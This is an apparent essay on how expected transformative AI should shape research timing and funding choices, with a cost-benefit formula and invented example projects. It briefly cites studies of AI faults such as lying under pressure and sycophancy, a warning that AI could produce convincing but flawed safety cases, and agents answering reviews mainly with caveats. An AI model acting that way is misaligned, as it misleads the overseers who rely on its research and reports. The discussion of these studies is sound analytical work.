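### Questions that can't wait

Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors recommend a "just-in-time" approach to AI strategy, partly because of nearsightedness too. Under this approach, researchers give priority to questions that people have to answer before the capacity for such research grows a hundredfold. They guess that the hundredfold growth will take about five years, with a range of 1.5 to 15. Ord and Cotton-Barratt discussed the proposal when they debated how far to discount research that AI might later do. The table gives some of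 the paper's examples of these questions.

| Area | Work on now | Leave for later |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Rules for managing weaker AI systems | Legal systems for living alongside superintelligent agents |
| Political power | Which checks and balances will stop working as AI spreads | Preventing coups that require very powerful AI |
| AI welfare | Which early decisions would be hard to reverse | Exactly how companies should respond to what AIs report about themselves |
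| Deals with AI | Whether AIs able to make deals will appear before anyone wants one | Exactly which goals would lead a misaligned AI to accept a deal |
| Space | Concepts and coalitions that could help later negotiators | How to divide up galaxies |

They would postpone a late-stage question unless there is a specific reason to answer it now, such as a precedent that governments are about to set. They would still make a quick first attempt at many postponed questions, in case they have misjudged the timing. They would not postpone some very basic questions, such as what sort of thing an AI system is, because AI may learn to do research with existing concepts before it can invent better ones. A commenter was sceptical of this exception because research on such questions is probably the slowest to do and the hardest to evaluate.

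Strategy research consists almost entirely of thinking, so AI could speed up nearly all of it. Another commenter pointed out that other preparations, such as monitoring and defences against biological threats, involve delays that AI can't easily remove. Suppose a monitoring system takes one year to design and five to build, and a serious danger will arrive in seven years. If people start now, they will finish a year before the danger arrives. If they wait five years for an AI that can design the system instantly, they will save a year of design work but finish three years after the danger arrives.

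A different objection to waiting is that people learn what good work looks like by doing some of it, just as it is easier to hire for a job you know how to do. They can then judge AI's answers and give it good examples to follow. This justifies some work now on questions that could otherwise wait, but not ten years on a question like how to divide up galaxies, since a few serious attempts may teach most of what people need to know.

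### Does AI add to human research or multiply it?

The value of this learning depends on how human and AI research combine. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* describes two possibilities. In the additive model, solving a problem takes a certain amount of research, whether people or AIs do it. In the multiplicative model, people manage AI researchers and get more useful work from the AIs if they understand the subject better.

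Suppose a problem takes 4,000 units of research. A team does 10 units a year for five years, then AI arrives and does 5,000 units a year. If the team's work and the AI's work simply add together, the AI has 3,950 units left to do and finishes in 288 days. An extra year's worth of human work beforehand would shorten that time by less than a day.

Now suppose the AI does 1,000 units a year for each year of experience the team has. Five years again gives 5,000 units a year, but a sixth year raises the rate to 6,000. The AI then finishes about 49 days sooner, so the extra year of human work is worth more than sixty times as much as in the additive case.

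One participant, replying to the post, doubts that human supervision will limit progress for long. If the AI can manage itself after a month, and then does 5,000 units of work a year regardless of what the team knows, the extra year of experience saves only about a week. The participant recommends working on oversight instead, such as ways to monitor an AI's reasoning or verify its results. Better oversight would let companies use more powerful models with the same risk of catastrophe, which would help every field. Another participant objects that nobody can measure that risk scientifically, so it would be hard to know when a model had become safe enough to use.

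One commenter's experience with current AI fits the multiplicative model. They get useful answers only on subjects they almost understand already, because on other subjects they can't tell a correct answer from a convincing mistake. This is another reason to keep experts in a field while waiting for later AI.

### Delaying the engineering

AI already writes much of the code researchers need, which is a reason to postpone projects that consist mostly of coding. One AI safety researcher compares postponing them to space travel, where a probe launched in 2040 might reach another star before one launched in 2025 because its engines would be better. He advises colleagues to assume, for instance, that coding time halves every year, and not to start a large project without a clear reason to do it now. Reviewing his own papers from 2024, he judged half of them badly timed, including one on attacks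 on AI models that have since become obsolete.

Suppose a project takes eight months of coding and four of thinking. If coding time halves every year, in two years the project will take two months of coding and four of thinking. Twelve months of labour could then produce two such results instead of one, but they would not both be ready until three years from now. A researcher should wait only if she thinks it more likely than not that the results will still be useful by then. If she waits, she can spend the first two years on work that needs little code.

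Starting a project later rarely means finishing it sooner. If coding time halves every year and a team can't change tools partway through, waiting helps it finish sooner only if the coding would take more than about 17 months with today's tools. For example, a team that waited a year before starting a four-year coding job would finish in three years, including the wait. If the team can adopt better tools as they appear, waiting doesn't help it finish sooner.

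The most serious objection came from a commenter, who feared that researchers who save their effort for a final sprint could wait past the best moment without realising it. That mistake would do real harm in AI safety, which has a deadline, but would matter less for a history of medieval trade. The researcher also admits that writing the badly timed papers made him much better at his job, so some of their value was training.

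AI progress on coding is also too uneven to assume that coding time will halve every year. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports OpenAI's own estimates of how often its agents complete research tasks without human help. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% in March 2026 to 35% in October. But the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run and only 25% of those that involved writing software to run finished models. Work that looked finished could also contain mistakes that took people a lot of effort to correct. A project that needs reliable software may therefore gain less from waiting than one that needs a quick prototype.

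### Leaving a theory for AI to finish

Vladimir_Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argues that research people would need decades to make useful is still worth doing now, even if AI may arrive in a few years. His reason is that even a very incomplete theory gives people something to hand to later AI, which could then develop it quickly. Without one, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgment about what to study. His main example is agent foundations, the theoretical study of how agents reason and make decisions.

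A commenter replied that short timelines probably still reduce the usefulness of such work by a factor of about ten. Work on distant theory also takes time away from the safety of current systems and from policy. If the theory is wrong, handing it to AI could entrench the mistake. Nesov's argument therefore shows that the work can keep some value, but not that it is a better use of time than the alternatives. The argument is most persuasive for someone who is unusually good at theory and would contribute little to policy.

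The AI also has to pursue the theory. Nikola Jurkovic thinks whether it does will mostly depend on the leaders of AI companies, so researchers should now be building credibility and agreement about why their approach would help. John Wentworth replied that anyone could direct a publicly available model. Others answered that the companies control the computing power and might stop selling access to their best models. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence for this worry. Its tests couldn't include Anthropic's strongest model because the company had deliberately limited the model's abilities on frontier AI research.

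Collecting data on slow processes for later AI to use may be a safer investment than developing a theory. Another commenter pointed out that most research on ageing consists of collecting such data. If AI arrives in ten years, a study that starts now can provide ten years of measurements from the same people, while one that starts in five years can provide only five. Even a very intelligent AI couldn't go back and take the missing blood samples. Similar reasoning applies to records of animal disease or regional climate.

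### Faults that a test can measure

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested how well AI can do alignment research when success is easy to measure. The study covered ten known faults of language models, such as lying under pressure or agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs. For each fault, five AI agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods, trying them on a small model and comparing scores on public tests. For all ten, the top method also reduced the fault on a test the agents had never seen.

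The researchers also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the faults, giving each up to eight hours. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. The test conditions favoured the AI, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the AI's score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But an agent cost about $4 an hour and a person $150, so even a much smaller advantage would matter.

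In the experiment, thirty runs started from a human researcher's idea, and in another thirty the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, whereas the first should have done better if human guidance multiplied the agents' output. For problems like these, an extra human idea seems to add little.

Earlier human research still helped in other ways. All the agents started with a survey of published papers, and nearly every method they designed against one of the faults built on a technique from 2023. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey in a single trial, the agents closed 21% of the gap to a perfect score instead of 29%. People had also chosen the faults and built the tests. Chen and colleagues warn that the agents have nothing to improve against when a fault has no test. A researcher who worries about an unmeasured fault may therefore do more good by designing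 a test for it than by looking for a cure.

### Questions without a clear measure of success

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents harder questions, taken from two unpublished papers by human researchers. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when new data differ from a model's training data. The agents had six days, $3,000 of AI usage for each question and extra computing power for experiments. The original researchers then graded the agents' papers as they would submissions to a leading conference. They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

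The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing faulty computing environments. Their first ideas were similar to the researchers'. But they tested those ideas on small or artificial data sets, abandoned the most ambitious ones within ten hours and never started over. Other AI systems repeatedly reviewed the agents' drafts and found many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents responded mainly by adding caveats.

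This looks more like the multiplicative model, since an experienced supervisor might have told the agents to start again on the second day. But Kirgis and colleagues didn't test whether such advice would help. They also studied only two questions, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers. Some of the team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself beyond human control. A repeat of one question with a different company's model had similar problems.

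Newer models have improved at part of this work. Jaffe and Sherburn gave AI models and human experts eight fixed research problems. A separate AI wrote all the code, so the test measured only how well the participants designed experiments and interpreted results. The best expert needed 2.3 times as much computing time as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). All the problems gave quick feedback that was easy to check, so the result mainly shows that AI can now outdo experts at designing experiments once someone has chosen a good question.

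Choosing the question still seems harder for AI. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) asked six models, including Opus 5.5, to propose small experiments based on recent papers. Other AI models judged 194 of the 415 proposals to be sound, valuable and new, but only about 5% opened a new direction. When the models ranked their own proposals, there was no evidence that their top-ranked proposal was better than the first one they wrote. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* describes a study of 936 papers that AI agents wrote on broad themes chosen by humans. Of these papers, 20% introduced a new method, concept or type of problem, compared with 89% of human papers, though the agents' papers scored higher for rigour.

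Research done by AI can also cause problems when it is hard to check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that AI could produce a convincing case that a system is safe, with serious errors that neither people nor other AIs notice. People might then release the system, wrongly believing they have aligned it. Good human judgment would be very valuable in that situation, but people would have to develop it before the AI produced its case.

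For someone choosing what to learn, this favours practice in picking questions and judging evidence over practice in writing training code. It is less clear how long the advantage will last. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the best models' efficiency at using computing time had doubled every three months since December 2025, while their final scores relative to the experts doubled every 14.6 months. If both trends held over a two-year course, efficiency would rise 256-fold and scores would about triple. Jurkovic thinks there might be a period when agents are very good at carrying out research but not at managing it, and AI companies are eager to hire human experts to supervise many of them. People without recognised credentials or good relations with the companies would be less likely to get those jobs. A student who wants such a job might do better to get research experience and a published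 paper within a year than to begin a five-year doctorate.

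## How do the losses and gains add up for a particular project?

A student who chooses between a doctorate and a quick paper has several effects of AI to weigh at once. AI may do her research first, a catastrophe may cut her career short, or AI companies may pay well for her judgement. Funders face a similar mix of losses and gains in almost every grant. The formula used earlier for protective work combines them:

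V = N + (1 − d)(1 − q)mL

V is the project's expected value, N is the benefit it brings before transformative AI, and L is the benefit it would bring later if AI changed nothing. The chances of catastrophe (d) and redundancy (q) reduce the later benefit, and AI multiplies what remains by m.

The formula is a simplification for comparing projects, not an established result. For example, it treats redundancy as all or nothing. If AI does half of a project's job, a funder can set m to 0.5 or raise q, but shouldn't do both.

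### How large a gain makes up for the losses

The later benefits keep their full expected value when (1 − d)(1 − q)m equals 1, so the break-even value of m is 1/((1 − d)(1 − q)). If d is 10% and q is 50%, this is 1/(0.9 × 0.5), or about 2.2. If d stays at 10% and q is 90%, it is about 11.

| | q = 10% | q = 50% | q = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 0% | 1.1 | 2.0 | 10 |
| d = 10% | 1.2 | 2.2 | 11 |
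| d = 50% | 2.2 | 4.0 | 20 |

The better-supported estimate of m for DNA screening was 1.4. With d at 10%, screening then keeps its later value only if q is below about 21%. With the more speculative estimate of 5, q can be as high as about 78%. If AI is 90% likely to make a piece of work redundant, m would have to be about 11 for the work to keep its value. An m that high would be extraordinary, so such work will nearly always lose value.

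The right m is an average over the futures in which the work still matters. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be slow or fast. If it is slow, q is 10% and m is 1. If it is fast, q is 90% and m is 5, because fast AI makes the problem much worse but usually solves it too. If there is no risk of catastrophe, the later benefits are worth (0.5 × 0.9 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 5)L, or 0.7L. Averaging q and m separately gives 50% and 3, which would make the benefits worth 1.5L. This is more than twice the correct figure because m is large mostly in futures where AI does the job anyway.

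### Why an average can mislead

Suppose a project would be worth 1 unit without AI. AI has a 50% chance of solving the problem and making the work worthless, a 30% chance of leaving its value unchanged, and a 20% chance of making it five times as valuable. The expected value is 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 5, or 1.3 units. AI therefore raises the project's expected value by 30%, even though there is a 50% chance that the work is wasted.

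The most likely outcome is that the work is wasted, so judging the project by that outcome alone would mean dropping it. One future in five accounts for 77% of the expected value of 1.3, so that average does not mean AI usually helps the project a little. The next table keeps the 50% chance of waste and changes the other inputs.

| Chance that AI raises the value | Twofold gain | Threefold | Fivefold | Tenfold |
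|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| 10% | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.4 |
| 20% | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| 30% | 0.80 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 3.2 |

With a fivefold gain, AI raises the project's value only if the chance of that gain is above 12.5%. AI would therefore raise the value at a 20% chance but not at 10%, and hardly anyone can tell those two chances apart for an event like this.

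Such estimates are often fragile. Rethink Priorities (2023) built software to compare projects in global health, animal welfare and existential risk, and found that much of a project's expected value comes from unlikely combinations of extreme inputs. This was true even of fairly simple short-term projects.

One precaution is to discount the best outcomes. In one risk setting of its current model, Rethink Priorities gives progressively less weight to simulated results above the 97.5th percentile. This would barely affect a 20% chance of a fivefold gain but would greatly affect a 2% chance of a fiftyfold gain, even though both add the same amount to the expected value, because the fiftyfold gain lies entirely within the top 2.5% of results. Rethink Priorities says the threshold is a judgement call.

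A funder can't remove the risk by making a hundred such grants, because most of them would succeed or fail together depending on how AI develops. She can reduce it by also funding projects that don't depend on AI. Suppose she values results by their square root, so that four times the benefit counts only twice as much, and an alternative always yields 1 unit for the same cost. She should then put about a quarter of her money into the uncertain project, whereas a funder who cares only about expected value should put in all of it.

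Paying in stages also helps. If half of the project's cost falls after the funder has learned whether AI solved the problem, she has a 50% chance of saving that half. Her expected cost drops from 1 to 0.75, and each unit she spends yields 1.73 units of benefit instead of 1.3.

### Three invented projects

In this example, three projects cost the same and transformative AI arrives in ten years. A malaria programme gives children preventive medicine for two rainy seasons, and a tenth of its benefit comes much later, when the children earn more as adults because they were healthier. A search for a new drug will help no patients for fifteen years, but a great many after that. A rule would require automated laboratories to check their customers before producing anything for them, which would prevent little harm today but could prevent much more once AI can design pathogens.

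| Project | N | L | d | q | m | Value without AI | Value with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria programme | 90 | 10 | 10% | 20% | 1 | 100 | 97 |
| Drug search | 0 | 300 | 10% | 80% | 1.5 | 300 | 81 |
| Laboratory rule | 5 | 35 | 10% | 40% | 6 | 40 | 118 |

The drug search has an m of 1.5 because AI could make any drug cheaper to manufacture and deliver. The rule has a q of 40% because governments might pass it anyway, or AI might provide a better defence. Without AI, the drug search would be by far the best project and the rule would be the worst, but AI reverses the order.

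The result depends on a different input for each project:

| Project | Input changed | Value with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Malaria programme | AI arrives after one year, so N is 45 and L is 55 | 85 |
| Drug search | q is 60% instead of 80% | 162 |
| Laboratory rule | m is 2 instead of 6 | 43 |

The malaria programme loses little even if AI arrives partway through. The drug search is the best of the three if q is below about 71% and the other inputs stay the same. The rule beats the malaria programme only if m is above 4.9.

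Arrival dates matter just as much. If transformative AI took more than forty years to arrive, all three projects might deliver all their benefits first and be worth as much as they would without AI. A 13% chance of such a late arrival is enough to make the drug search the best choice again. The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave about a 40% chance that AGI won't exist by 2065. Transformative AI may come earlier than AGI, but the drug search is probably still the best choice for someone who shares their view, while the rule is the best choice for someone who shares the AI Futures Project's dates.

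A funder can use the same figures to decide how much effort to put into estimating an input. If q for the drug search is equally likely to be 60% or 95%, the search is worth 91 units on average, so she would choose the rule, which is worth 118. If she could learn the correct q before choosing, she could expect 140 units. She could therefore spend about 15% of her budget on learning it and still expect slightly more than 118.

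Rethink Priorities makes a stronger claim for such research, arguing that for someone allocating hundreds of millions of dollars, even a 0.001% improvement in how well the money is spent could justify $1 million of modelling. The arithmetic doesn't work, because 0.001% of $200 million is $2,000. A 0.5% improvement would be enough, though, and a better estimate of q can easily improve the spending by more than that.

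### Is there a usable rule of thumb?

Few donors will estimate five inputs for every grant, but Clatterbuck argued that no general percentage can replace those estimates, because AI can also raise the value of a project. She was replying to a commenter who had suggested to her and her colleagues that transformative AI might cut the expected value of other causes by 50–90%. The commenter argued that moving substantial resources into AI could be justified even if work on factory farming kept 30% of its value.

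Among the invented projects, AI leaves the malaria programme with 97% of its value and the drug search with 27%, but raises the laboratory rule to 296%. The three together keep 67%, so cutting each project's value by a third would give the right total but be badly wrong for the drug search and the rule. A flat cut also can't change how the projects rank. Even after a cut of 90%, the drug search would still look best, so the cut wouldn't help a foundation that can't fund AI work choose which grants to make.

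Another commenter proposed giving less to slow projects on poverty, animals and climate, giving more to AI, and keeping funding steady for work on pandemics and nuclear war, which AI could make more likely. This more detailed rule would work fairly well for all three invented projects, but less well for slow work that AI makes more valuable, such as building drug regulators in poor countries.

The same commenter believed that funding for catastrophic risks other than AI had fallen dramatically. Clatterbuck thought the way funders define their causes could contribute to this. Suppose a foundation spends $100 million a year on catastrophic risks, $60 million of it on AI. If it raises AI spending to $80 million without increasing the total, it halves the money for pandemics and nuclear war, even if AI has made both problems worse.

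Clatterbuck's organisation later launched its fund with a flat 40% discount, which Marcus Davis had chosen after informal conversations. When a reader questioned giving 46% of the money to animal welfare, Davis replied that even a 90% discount would send little more to AI. That discount would also reduce the total for catastrophic risks, probably because it applied to biosecurity and nuclear work too. A discount intended to allow for AI could therefore take money from fields that AI may make more important. Davis said that later versions might treat biosecurity and nuclear work differently.

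### When work on AI is worth more anyway

A funder who can support any cause also has to compare her current projects with the alternatives. One of Clatterbuck's critics argued that AI is so important that work on it almost always outweighs other work, in which case undercutting hardly matters. If an AI safety project costs as much as the laboratory rule and yields 500 units, it is still the better choice after the rule's value rises from 40 to 118.

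Clatterbuck replied that some large projects on factory farming or climate change might have huge effects that AI won't bring about by itself. She added that the best choice also depends on where other people put their money and effort, and on what a person is unusually good at. An epidemiologist who would be a tenth as productive in AI policy should stay in epidemiology even if AI policy is five times as valuable for the average worker. These are good reasons to compare particular projects, but Clatterbuck didn't estimate how often the AI project would be the better choice.

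Rethink Priorities says its fund doesn't put everything into AI risk because many AI projects are speculative, malaria charities help people now, and even slight aversion to risk favours spreading the money. The first reason adds little, because an estimate of expected value should already include a low chance of success. Helping people now is a stronger reason for donors who prioritise the present generation, though an AI catastrophe would harm that generation too. Aversion to risk favours malaria nets if a donor wants to be sure of achieving something, but it may favour AI safety if the donor most wants to avoid a terrible future.

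Diminishing returns are a better argument, at least for large funders. Suppose the next dollar does five times as much good in AI safety as in malaria prevention. Under logarithmic returns, that advantage disappears once total spending on AI safety has grown fivefold. Someone giving $1,000 won't get anywhere near that point. If she accepts the factor of five and cares only about expected value, she should give it all to AI safety. A group of donors with billions of dollars might reach that point within a few years.

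Rethink Priorities bases its recommended split on a budget of $200 million. Its model allocates the money $2 million at a time and lowers each fund's score as that fund receives more. Webster's *Cross-Cause Fund* reports that the fund's first round distributed just over $700,000. Diminishing returns are a weak reason to split so small a sum. The split makes more sense as advice to many donors, if enough of them follow it.

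Moral uncertainty can be a reason to split even a small budget between causes. Rethink Priorities argues that putting everything into one cause requires extreme confidence in one's judgements about animals, risk and the distant future. A donor torn between saving children now and protecting future generations may want to do some of each. But uncertainty alone doesn't determine how much each cause should get, and it is compatible with giving most of the money to AI.

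### Finding reasons to carry on

People who have spent years on malaria or animal welfare would like to hear that their work still matters. A commenter worried that analyses like Clatterbuck's would encourage them to make small adjustments and ask only whether their current work is useless, when they should ask whether something else would do far more good. The commenter would be surprised if the most important causes were nearly the same under short AI timelines as under long ones.

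MacAskill has a similar worry in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*. Some effective altruists want their movement to be "principles-first", following its principles wherever they lead instead of identifying with particular causes. MacAskill agrees with this but fears that people use it as an excuse to keep the causes they always had. Clatterbuck acknowledged the danger and said her team didn't want to push people from one mistake into the opposite one.

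Wishful thinking can easily distort the formula's result. If the head of the drug search puts q at 60% and an outsider puts it at 80%, the head's estimate of the project's value is twice as high, and nobody can prove either of them wrong. Rethink Priorities argues that explicit models make bias harder to hide, because others can see exactly which number they disagree with. This holds for a few large inputs, such as how much a chicken's suffering counts, but less so for many small choices that all bias the result in the same direction.

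Davis and a reader disagreed about this when Rethink Priorities launched its fund. After asking the chatbot Claude to rank the researchers' interests, the reader complained that half the team had been strong advocates for animal welfare and none seemed especially interested in global health. Davis said those researchers weren't the principal contributors and asked which specific inputs were wrong. The reader answered that when a project involves perhaps hundreds of subjective decisions, the people making them deserve scrutiny. A team's background is poor evidence that any particular number is wrong, but it is a good reason to have outsiders estimate some of the inputs independently. For a single grant, someone with no stake in the project could write down q and m before anyone calculates the grant's value.

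Motives can also draw people towards AI. MacAskill says some employers offer new technical safety researchers around $1 million a year, including equity, for exciting, high-status work. A malaria researcher with such an offer may find the argument that AI outweighs everything else more convincing than she otherwise would.

### How rare are projects that gain?

Clatterbuck's critic also doubted that considering AI would often make projects chosen without AI in mind look much better. That is a reasonable starting assumption about the projects funders already support.

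But projects that gain value may be more common among those nobody funds yet. One of Clatterbuck's examples is a campaign to outlaw a farming technology that AI would use to make factory farms more efficient and crueller. Without AI, there would be little reason to run the campaign.

Suppose a foundation supports 20 out of 1,000 possible projects, and AI makes a random 50 of the 1,000 five times as valuable. On average, the foundation will support one of those 50 and not the other 49. If an unsupported project typically did a third as much good as a supported one, each of the 49 would now typically do about 1.7 times as much good as the foundation's typical grant did before. Rare gains are therefore a weak reason to continue existing work, but a good reason to reconsider proposals that weren't worth funding before.

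### What funders and advisers did in 2025 and 2026

Organisations have mostly responded to AI by changing what they work on, which they can do without estimating how much value other work has lost. In 2025, for example, 80,000 Hours decided to focus its new efforts on helping people work on the transition to AGI, while keeping its older material on other problems available.

In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill proposes that effective altruism keep global health, factory farming, AI safety and biosecurity as causes, and add others such as AI character, the welfare of AI systems, AI-enabled coups, and the governance of space. He rejects the views that the movement should fade away as AI safety grows or return to its original causes. He suggests that about 15% of people in the movement should work mainly on causes outside the traditional ones for now, rising to 30% or more,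 and that at least half should consider moving to such a cause within a few years.

He supports these shares with arguments about importance and neglect rather than calculating them from a discount on the older causes. He also admits that the new fields have few organisations or fellowships that could take people on, so most people would have to follow other careers until those fields grow. His case is weaker for anyone who thinks an AI takeover is very likely, since preventing one would then matter more than everything else on his list.

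Coefficient Giving describes the choice of causes as a philanthropist's most important decision. It has a fund called Navigating Transformative AI and others for causes such as lead exposure and global health research. *Announcing Our New $120M Abundance And Growth Fund*, published when the organisation was called Open Philanthropy, introduced another for economic growth and scientific progress. The organisation's large budget outside AI shows that it still sees value in that work, but we can't tell from the budget how much, if at all, it discounts that value because of AI.

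Rethink Priorities did put a number on the effect. *2025 Results, 2026 Plans and Funding Needs* (Davis, kierangreig and colleagues, 2025) listed whether AI timelines "trump everything" among its questions for 2026. The organisation sought $825,000 to expand its comparisons across causes. According to Rethink Priorities, only 2% of effective altruists' priority-setting effort in 2025 went to such comparisons, and the rest went to dividing resources among causes and choosing projects within them. The organisation launched its fund on 20 May 2026 and has since replaced the flat discount with a separate multiplier for each recipient fund.

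On the invented figures, the multiplier would be 0.98 for the malaria programme, 0.3 for the drug search and 3.3 for the laboratory rule, before any allowance for catastrophe. Separate multipliers are a clear improvement on a flat discount, but Rethink Priorities still evaluates whole funds, and one fund may support both fast and slow projects. A fund that divided its money equally between the malaria programme and the drug search would have a multiplier of 0.47, far too low for the malaria programme and too high for the drug search. A donor who used only that figure might abandon the fund, even though its managers could keep the malaria programme and replace the drug search.
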